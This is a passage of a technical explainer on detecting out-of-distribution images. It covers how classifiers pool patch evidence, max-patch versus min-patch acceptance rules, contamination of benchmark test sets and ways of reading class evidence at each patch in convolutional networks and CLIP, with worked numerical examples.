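# Detecting unfamiliar images from local patch confidence and the spatial sharpness of class evidence

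## How a classifier turns many patches into one confidence score

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that a picture belongs to no class on the list, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the picture to a person. Most detectors compute one number for the classifier's confidence in the whole picture and treat a low number as a warning. In many networks, that number is based on an average over the picture's regions, which loses information about individual regions. Two other signals can recover some of this information. They are the confidence of the most convincing region and the degree to which the evidence for a class is concentrated in a few regions.

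### Familiar and unfamiliar images

An in-distribution (ID) image is one the detector should accept, usually because it shows a known class. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one it should flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, defines an image as OOD when its true class is missing from the classifier's list. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, so a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a classifier trained on it. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID if dogs are on the list.

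The same rule applies to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which can classify images from class names alone. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, so hardly any everyday object is new to it. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines OOD by the task's class names, regardless of what was in the training set.

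Unfamiliar images vary widely in difficulty, from near-OOD images, which closely resemble the known classes, to far-OOD images, which plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near and count digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class collection, is too varied to sort this way by content, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The labels are therefore a little loose. Zhang and colleagues class iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far-OOD for ImageNet, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as near. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead sorts test sets into near, mid and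 far by measuring the distances between them in CLIP's feature space.

A classifier can be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. In this field, "confident" only means that one class receives most of the probability, and the probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, with no entry for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs. Training rewards only features that separate cats from dogs, so if an airplane happens to trigger some of the dog features, the network can output "dog" with high confidence, although the airplane looks like neither animal. A classifier's output expresses uncertainty about which known label fits. The paper's general point is that this differs from uncertainty about whether any known label fits, which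 detectors use the output to estimate.

### From picture to probabilities

Modern image networks process a picture in layers, and the last spatial layer still keeps a rough layout of the scene. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps from that layer to a confidence score. The layer outputs a feature map, a grid of $H \times W$ cells that each contain a vector of features. A patch is one cell of this grid. In GoogLeNet, an older and well-studied network, the grid is 7 by 7, so there are $N = 49$ patches.

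Call the feature vector of patch $j$ $z_j$. Global average pooling replaces the grid by the mean of its vectors:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j$$

A linear layer then gives each known class $k$ a raw score, its logit, from a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ called the bias:

$$f_k = w_k \cdot \bar z + b_k$$

Finally the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

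$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{f_m}}$$

The exponentials turn a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability, which is one reason the output is rarely close to uniform, even for meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

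### Three global scores

A global score is a single number that a detector computes from the pooled representation. By convention, a higher value of any of the three scores below means a more familiar image.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest, the maximum softmax probability, often shortened to MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k \, p_k$$

MSP carries some information about whether an image is ID or OOD because the top logit usually stands further above the rest for ID images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) documents this pattern for both ordinary classifiers and CLIP. But MSP depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change it.

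The energy score keeps the overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy as a quantity that is low for familiar inputs, so detectors use its negative:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

The two scores are related by $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k f_k - S_{\text{energy}}$. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so the subtraction cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD images. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, comparing a CIFAR-10 photograph with an OOD picture of a house number. Softmax confidence was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

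Maximum concept matching (MCM), from Ming and colleagues, is the counterpart for CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. The detector writes a sentence for every known class ("this is a photo of a dog"), encodes it, and takes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the sentence's vector and the image's vector. The similarities then play the part of logits:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

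The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences, and Ming and colleagues set it to 1. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with a thousand classes this score can never exceed about 0.007. As a probability that would be absurd. As a way of ranking images it works, because an OOD image tends to have nearly equal similarity to every class name, while for an ID image one name stands out. (CLIP does not form its image vector by plain averaging, a complication that matters once one reads its patches singly.)

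### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

A detector compares the score with a threshold, accepting images at or above it and flagging those below. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of ID images, which requires no OOD examples. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at that threshold. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 95%.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose two ID images score 0.90 and 0.80 and two OOD images score 0.85 and 0.30. The ID image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

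AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, so misleading probabilities can still make a useful detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 90% on the noise images that received 91% confidence from the digit classifier, because real digits usually scored even higher.

FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as positive, which gives FPR95 the meaning above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

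For global scores on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 51.04% with MSP and 33.01% with energy over six OOD sets. The task is harder with ImageNet's thousand classes, where Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured 76.96% with MSP and 71.03% with energy over four sets. MCM also does worse with more classes. Its average FPR95 with a small CLIP model was 0.33% when ten ImageNet classes were known and 32.58% when a hundred were.

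Newer networks have improved detection of far-OOD images much more than of near-OOD ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs that show no ImageNet class, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong current classifier. The best of them accepted 1.2% of OOD plant photographs and 65.0% of the mislabelled images. Energy accepted slightly fewer of the mislabelled images than MSP (67.2% against 70.5%) but had a worse AUROC (68.9% against 74.4%). On ResNet-50, an older network, energy had the worse FPR95 too. I would not infer a general ranking from these results, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than the choice of score.

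The remaining errors come from relying on the logits alone. *CORE* (2026) points out that a score computed this way cannot detect an OOD image whose logits look confident, and near-OOD images often produce such logits. Li, Lu and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which familiar images receive low confidence because they contain several known classes that compete for the probability. Many ImageNet photographs are like this, and logit-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

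### What the average discards

Pooling and the linear layer are both linear operations, so their order does not matter. Put the definition of $\bar z$ into the formula for the logit and move the weights inside the sum:

$$f_k = w_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j + b_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(w_k \cdot z_j\right) + b_k$$

The patch logit $w_k \cdot z_j$ is the score for class $k$ at patch $j$. The global logit is the mean of the patch logits plus the bias. This identity is the basis of class activation maps, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced to show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. The paper uses a sum instead of a mean and sets the bias to zero, which changes little besides the scale. The grid of patch logits for one class is its class map. Computing it requires no retraining or marking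 of objects by hand, because it uses the classifier's existing weights.

The identity is exact when average pooling feeds directly into a linear layer. It fails if the network pools in another way or applies a nonlinear step in between. Because the global logit is an average, a patch logit of 8 in a 7 by 7 grid adds only 8/49, or about 0.16, to it. Patch logits can also be negative, so evidence against a class in one part of the image can cancel evidence for it in another.

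The softmax of an average generally differs from the average of the softmaxes. As a small example, suppose a classifier has two classes and no bias, and two images have four patches each. The patch logits for the first class are (8, 0, 0, 0) in image A and (2, 2, 2, 2) in image B. The logits for the second class are all zero in both images.

| Quantity | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch logits, first class | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
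| Global logit, first class | 2 | 2 |
| MSP of the whole image | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Energy score of the whole image | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Patch probabilities, first class | 0.9997, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| Mean of the patch probabilities | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Highest patch logit | 8 | 2 |

Raising a logit from 2 to 8 increases the probability only from 0.88 to almost 1, while lowering it from 2 to 0 reduces it by 0.38. In image A, the three empty patches therefore lower the mean patch probability more than the full patch raises it, and the mean drops to 0.62. The mean patch energy of image A, by contrast, is 2.52, which is higher than the whole image's energy of 2.13. A detector that computes confidence for each patch and then combines the results can therefore give a different score from one that pools the patches first.

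Image A has the higher peak, with all its evidence in one patch, while image B has a low peak and perfectly even evidence. MSP, energy and every other score computed from the global logits alone must give both images the same value. Several measures could quantify how concentrated the evidence is. The example does not show which image is familiar, because image A could be a small known object on a plain background or an unknown object with one misleading detail.

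## Whether an image with known and unknown objects counts as familiar

A mixed image shows both a known and an unknown object. A photograph of a kangaroo beside a car is one example, if the classifier was trained to recognize cars but not kangaroos. Even perfect patch scores, high on the car and low on the kangaroo, don't determine whether the detector should accept the photograph. That depends on what the user wants to flag, and the two obvious choices lead to opposite formulas.

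### Two acceptance rules

Let $c_j$ be the patch confidence at patch $j$, for example the highest probability that any known class receives there.

Under the any-patch rule, an image is familiar if at least one region shows a known class. The score is the best-patch score:

$$S_{\text{any}} = \max_j c_j$$

Under the every-patch rule, an image is unfamiliar if at least one region is unfamiliar. The score is the lowest patch confidence:

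$$S_{\text{every}} = \min_j c_j$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and an image has four patches with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The any-patch rule accepts the image because the maximum, 0.95, is above the threshold, while the every-patch rule flags it because the minimum, 0.30, is below. If two photographs had these same scores and the user wanted to accept one and flag the other, no formula based on the scores alone could get both right.

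The global logit averages over patches, so whether a mixed image counts as familiar under global confidence depends partly on how much of the picture each object fills. Global confidence therefore follows neither rule. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in CLIP, whose pooling step has no information about which objects are known, so an unknown object dilutes the evidence for a known one.

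Both rules are sensitive to single errors. Suppose each patch of a wholly unfamiliar image has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. With a 7 by 7 grid, the any-patch rule would accept 39% of such images. Likewise, if each patch of a familiar image had a 1% chance of failing, the every-patch rule would reject 39% of familiar images. Real patches overlap in content, so the true figures would usually be lower, but a threshold that suits single patches will rarely suit the highest or lowest score in an image.

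The every-patch rule also needs a model of normal background. Sky, walls and grass may match none of a classifier's object classes, and then the minimum would flag many ordinary photographs.

### A stretcher, a road and a skin lesion

| Image | Any-patch rule | Every-patch rule | Rule the use needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretcher with people, for sorting photographs | Accept | Flag | Any-patch |
| Known car and unknown animal, for driving | Accept | Flag | Every-patch |
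| Known skin lesion with ink beside it, for diagnosis | Accept | Flag | Any-patch, if the ink does not affect the diagnosis |

"Stretcher" is an ImageNet class, and Miyai and colleagues point out that most of its photographs also show people, whom they count as unknown objects. Someone who wants to find pictures of stretchers needs the any-patch rule, since the every-patch rule would reject most of them. Other uses may need a different rule, so their detector has an adjustable weight that controls how readily it accepts mixed images.

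A driving system has the opposite need, because it must notice an animal on the road however many familiar cars surround it. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test set of 100 street scenes, each containing at least one object that fits none of the known classes, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. The known classes are the 19 in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, and they include road, buildings and sky, so most ordinary background counts as known. About 82% of the pixels show known classes and 14% show unknown objects, so a detector that used the any-patch rule would probably accept nearly all of these scenes.

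Chan and colleagues also built a set of 327 images for a different task, finding any obstacle on the road, known or unknown. Neither rule fits this task. A familiar object can block the road too, so the system has to locate an object as well as determine whether it is familiar.

Taken literally, the every-patch rule would raise far too many alarms on the road. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) scores individual points from a laser scanner instead of image patches. Its test data contain about 194 million points in 1,960 scans, of which 87,499 belong to unexpected objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of these, the system also flags 20.55 million normal points, or about 10,500 per scan, down from 67.54 million in total for the system it builds on. A rule that rejected a scan because of one unfamiliar point would reject practically every scan, so a usable rule would have to require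 more, such as a cluster of unfamiliar points.

In the invented skin example, a classifier knows several kinds of lesion, and the photograph shows one of them next to a pen mark. The any-patch rule suits a doctor who wants the lesion diagnosed, as long as the ink does not change the classifier's answer. A clinic that wants to keep marked photographs out of a training set needs the every-patch rule. The any-patch rule would be dangerous if the picture showed a familiar mole beside an unfamiliar growth, because the mole alone would get the image accepted. Locating each lesion first and scoring it separately would be safer.

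### Why industrial inspection looks for the least familiar patch

Many of the anomaly detectors that factories use to find defective products follow the every-patch rule. Photographs of defect-free products are easy to collect, but defects range from thin scratches to missing parts, and listing them all in advance is impractical. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, therefore designed PatchCore to learn only from photographs of defect-free products. Its premise is that one anomalous patch makes the whole image anomalous.

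PatchCore first runs the defect-free photographs through a network pretrained on ImageNet. It takes patch features from the middle layers, averages each with its neighbours, and stores a representative subset in a memory bank $M$. For a new photograph, it measures the distance from each patch vector $z_j$ to the nearest stored vector and keeps the largest distance:

$$A = \max_j \min_{m \in M} \lVert z_j - m \rVert$$

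A high $A$ means an unfamiliar image, whereas a high $c_j$ means a familiar patch. The largest distance therefore identifies the least familiar patch, as the minimum does in the every-patch rule. PatchCore then increases the score if the nearest stored vector is unusual among the defect-free patches. It reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a standard set of product photographs.

Averaging the patch distances would dilute a scratch that fills a single patch. The maximum preserves the scratch's full distance, but it ignores the size and number of defects. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) acknowledges this weakness but uses the maximum because it tends to give good results. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a successor to PatchCore that accounts for correlations between features, also starts with the most anomalous patch's score and then reweights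 it.

The rule suits factories because each new photograph shows the same product in much the same setting, so the memory bank can cover the normal background as well as the product. A collection of everyday photographs has no such fixed background.

The two fields also have different targets. OOD detection is meant to find images outside the named classes, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats industrial inspection as a search for changes in appearance. An OOD detector should accept a scratched bottle because it is still a bottle, but a factory's detector should flag it because of the scratch.

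### Known objects in the standard test sets

OOD benchmarks for ImageNet rely on the any-patch rule, under which an image belongs in an OOD test set only if it shows no known class, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked whether the standard test sets meet this condition. They inspected 400 random images from each set for objects from the thousand ImageNet-1k classes, excluding unclear images from the count. Several of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k.

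| Test set | Content | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes far from ImageNet's in a word hierarchy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close to ImageNet's in that hierarchy | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random classes from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
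| 360OpenSet | Classes from an earlier ImageNet challenge | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled an older classifier | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, far smaller than the differences between the worst and best sets.

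Some of the overlap comes from the class lists, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. In incidental contamination, the label matches no known class but the photograph includes a known object, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". Comparing class names cannot reveal these objects. Textures43 leaves out four patterns that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", yet a fifth of its images show known objects.

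These errors matter for the best-patch score because Miyai and colleagues tested it on Places and Textures, which they describe as having no class overlap with ImageNet. By contrast, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports its Places results in a supplement because of the contamination.

### How a benchmark penalises a correct detection

One of the audit's examples shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. The stronger of two classifiers, a Vision Transformer, recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image. This counted as a false positive because the image came from an out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The weaker classifier, a ResNet-50, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as a success.

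A best-patch score is especially exposed to this penalty, because its purpose is to find known objects that fill only a few patches. A global score may miss the same objects and gain credit for it. Suppose a share $p$ of the test set shows known objects, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the truly OOD ones. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{FPR} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

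For Places, $p$ is about 0.595, and the distortion can be large. In an invented example, a global detector has $a = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, and a best-patch detector has $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. The best-patch detector makes half as many real errors, but its error rate on the benchmark is 58%, compared with 38% for the global detector. A detector that made no errors on truly OOD images would still score badly if it recognised the known objects.

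In their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared MSP with a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Removing images with known objects from Species lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent false positives contained known objects. The audit tested only detectors that score whole images, so a larger penalty for a best-patch score is an inference from how that score works.

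Contamination still affects results with newer classifiers. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors with EVA02-L and found that the best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 25.3% on all of Places and 40.2% on all of Species. The best FPR95 on a pool of cleaned images from eleven older sets was 12.2%. The pool also contains images from easier sets, so cleaning explains only part of the gap.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also released a replacement test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image and removed those in which a known object was even partly visible. Such checks are laborious and often inconclusive. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators review 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling had matched to no class. The annotators found a known object in 962 of them and could not decide about 980. The other 655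 are the OOD images that make up Fi-ImageNet-1k. Leaving these images in the validation set causes the reverse error, because the benchmark then penalises a detector for correctly rejecting them.

Older benchmarks label mixed images inconsistently. A photograph of a stretcher surrounded by people counts as ID because it comes from ImageNet, while one of oranges behind a flying fox counts as OOD because it comes from an OOD set. NINCO removes this inconsistency by excluding mixed images from the OOD side, so a good result on NINCO is not evidence that a detector would notice an unknown animal beside a known car. Testing that requires mixed images labelled according to the user's chosen rule. Another option is open-set object detection, which *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes as locating the known and unknown objects in an image separately, so the whole image doesn't need a single label.

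## Reading class evidence at each patch

The any-patch and every-patch rules both take the patch confidences $c_j$ as given. How a detector obtains them depends on the network. A convolutional network can apply its own classifier at every cell of the feature map. CLIP can compare every patch with the class names if its pooling step is bypassed. Any network can also score crops of the picture one at a time. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in how much the rest of the picture affects each patch's score.

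### The classifier at every cell

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the patch logit $w_k \cdot z_j$ already scores patch $j$ for class $k$. Adding the bias and applying the softmax at each patch gives probabilities:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z_j + b_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{w_m \cdot z_j + b_m}}, \qquad c_j = \max_k \, p_{jk}$$

In code, this means deleting the pooling step and running the linear layer at each cell with unchanged weights. Pei (2023), in *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found much higher confidence on the main object than on the background. The evidence is a few pictures with hand-picked cut-offs. Pei also used the probability of the photograph's true class, which a detector doesn't know. (The paper's main purpose is to train a detector on the low-scoring patches.)

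A 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image is coarse, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced class activation maps, removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, then added a new layer and retrained the network. It then failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, but classified images slightly less accurately.

The linear layer was also trained on averages of many vectors, but at each patch it is applied to a single vector, and single vectors vary more than averages. Patch logits can therefore be more extreme than global ones, so a threshold chosen for whole images can't simply be reused for patches.

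### Taking CLIP's pooling apart

CLIP forms its image vector from a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. In the versions of CLIP built on a ResNet, this step is called attention pooling. From the feature vector $x_j$ of each cell, two linear maps compute a key $k(x_j)$ and a value $v(x_j)$. A third map computes a query $q(\bar x)$ from the mean of all the cells. The better a cell's key matches the query, the more weight its value receives:

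$$a_j = \frac{e^{q(\bar x) \cdot k(x_j)/C}}{\sum_{i} e^{q(\bar x) \cdot k(x_i)/C}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant. A last linear layer $P$ projects the weighted sum into the space that images share with text. Because $P$ is linear and the weights add up to 1, it can move inside the sum:

$$x' = P\Big(\sum_j a_j \, v(x_j)\Big) = \sum_j a_j \, P(v(x_j))$$

Each term $P(v(x_j))$ is already a vector in the text space. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, used this to build MaskCLIP, which discards the query, the keys and the sum and keeps one vector per patch:

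$$x'_j = P(v(x_j))$$

The rest works as it does for whole images. Let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between $x'_j$ and the text vector for class $k$. The patch confidence is then

$$c_j = \max_k \frac{e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{s_{jm}/\tau}}$$

Miyai and colleagues use this formula in GL-MCM, mostly with ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with a 14 by 14 grid.

MaskCLIP needs no training, which its developers came to regard as essential. They had first fine-tuned a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, starting from CLIP's weights. It segmented the classes in its training data well but failed on others, probably because fine-tuning had broken the link between image features and text.

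Keeping the attention layer and reading its output at every position produces poor maps. Zhou, Loy and Dai point out that CLIP's training involves only the query that produces the image vector, so queries from other positions have had no training in this layer. The vectors $P(v(x_j))$ did take part in training, as terms of the sum.

The derivation simplifies CLIP in two ways. First, CLIP splits its vectors into several parts, called heads, each with its own attention weights, so no single weight $a_j$ applies to a whole patch. Second, in a Vision Transformer (ViT), the query comes from a special class token instead of the mean, the layer adds its input to its output, and further steps follow, including a nonlinear normalisation. For a ViT, the patch vectors are therefore only approximately the terms of a sum.

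Even when the sum is exact, the global similarity is not an average of the patch similarities, because cosine similarity ignores length. A whole image can therefore match a class name better than any of its patches does. Suppose two patches have the vectors (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), and the text vector points along (1, 0). Each patch has a cosine of 0.2 with the text. The average of the two patch vectors is (0.2, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the text because the components perpendicular to the text vector cancel.

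### Scoring crops

The third method cuts the picture into overlapping windows and runs the whole network on each one. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) use it in *Not All Layers Are Equal* to draw heatmaps for Voyager, a detector that chooses which of CLIP's layers to use for each image. Their windows are 224 pixels wide, and each starts 24 pixels after the last. They score each window separately, subtract the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. They then average the scores of the windows covering each point and blur the map slightly. Red marks areas that look familiar to the detector, and blue marks unfamiliar ones.

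A crop is an ordinary input for CLIP, so this method avoids the doubts about untrained queries and omitted steps. Nothing outside the crop can influence its score. However, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels needs 100 runs of the network instead of one. The resolution is also low because points near the centre of that picture lie in more than 80 windows, so averaging would smooth away a small, convincing detail.

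The published heatmaps show OOD images that Voyager rejected but two other detectors accepted, in several cases because patches of plants or texture looked familiar. De la Jara and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate such failures, so the examples don't indicate how common the failures are.

### A worked example of the patch softmax

Suppose a detector knows 60 classes and uses a temperature of 1. One patch has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with each of the other 59 names. Its confidence is

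$$c_j = \frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30} + 59\,e^{0.20}} = \frac{1.350}{1.350 + 72.063} \approx 0.0184$$

A uniform guess would give each class 1/60, or about 0.0167. The table compares this patch with three others.

| Patch | Highest cosine | Other 59 cosines | Patch confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0184 |
| Dog, with all cosines 0.05 lower | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0184 |
| Wall | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.0173 |
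| Exact tie | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0167 |

The range is narrow because the exponential is almost a straight line over such small differences. To a good approximation,

$$c_j \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \max_k s_{jk} - \bar s_j\right)$$

where $\bar s_j$ is the patch's average cosine over all class names. At this temperature, then, patch confidence mostly measures how far the best-matching name stands above the average name. Dividing by 60 makes that lead look tiny but, as with MCM for whole images, doesn't affect the ranking.

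Thresholds used in practice are on the same scale. In an experiment with 60 known classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Miyai and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0178 for the global MCM score. If the other 59 names tie, an image reaches that threshold when its similarity to the best name is about 0.067 higher than its similarity to the others. A temperature of 0.01, common in classification and segmentation, would raise the dog patch's confidence from 0.0184 to 0.997. Changing the temperature can also change which images a detector accepts.

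A background patch must have a top class too, since the softmax has no entry for "none of these" at a patch either. The highest of the 60 probabilities is above 1/60 unless all 60 cosines are exactly equal, which practically never happens. We therefore learn little about such a patch from its top class, and only the size of that class's lead can show that the match is weak.

### How far a patch can see

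A high score for "dog" at a patch in the corner of a picture suggests that the corner shows a dog only if the patch's features come from that corner. In most networks, they come partly from other areas of the picture.

For a convolutional network, the receptive field of a cell is the region of the picture whose pixels can affect it. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide and moves them $s_l$ pixels at a time, the width of the field is

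$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Two layers of 3-pixel filters, the first moving 2 pixels at a time, give a receptive field of $1 + 2 + 2 \times 2 = 7$ pixels. Deep networks have much larger fields. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. On a 224-pixel image, the field of even a corner cell in ResNet-50 covers the whole image.

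Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the cell more because they can affect it through more paths. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve and that most of it comes from a fraction of the field. A patch score from a convolutional network therefore reflects a region centred on its patch, with no sharp boundary.

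*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, which replace many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters so that each cell depends on a square of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each square, and the network averages the scores. With 17-pixel squares, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about as good as AlexNet (2012). With 33-pixel squares, each about 2% of the picture, the figure was 87.6%.

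Small pieces of an image contain a great deal of class evidence, but that evidence need not come from the object. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch in many of the training photographs. They also mistook the cut edges of a cucumber for a Granny Smith apple, and text on T-shirts for book jackets. A score that depends only on one small square can be high for the wrong reason, and the rest of the image cannot correct it.

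Brendel and Bethge also tested how much ordinary networks rely on local evidence. They masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then all together. If the parts don't interact, the individual changes in the class score add up to the joint change, as they do in a BagNet. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, where a patch score is harder to attribute to one place.

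### Background patches that describe the whole image

A Vision Transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others through self-attention, so the area it draws on covers the whole image from the first layer instead of widening gradually. MaskCLIP removes self-attention from the last layer only. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so MaskCLIP reads the patches after 11 rounds of this mixing.

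Some patches end up holding little information about their own location. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens made up 2.37% of the total in the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. They mostly appeared in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

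To find out what these long tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. A model predicting a token's position was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of long ones. Reconstructing the patch's pixels was also harder from long tokens. But long tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a set of car photographs, accuracy was 10.8% from one normal token and 85.2% from one long token. For aircraft, the figures were 17.1% and 79.1%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 69.0%. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

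A detector could therefore score a patch of blank sky high for "airplane" because the patch's token summarises a picture with an airplane elsewhere in it. The patch score would then be nearly a second global score. The token's unusual length would not show up in the score, since cosine similarity divides it out. This is an inference, because the experiments classified images with newly trained linear models and did not compare tokens with class names. But the same long tokens appeared in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, at both sizes examined.

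### When CLIP's maps highlight the background

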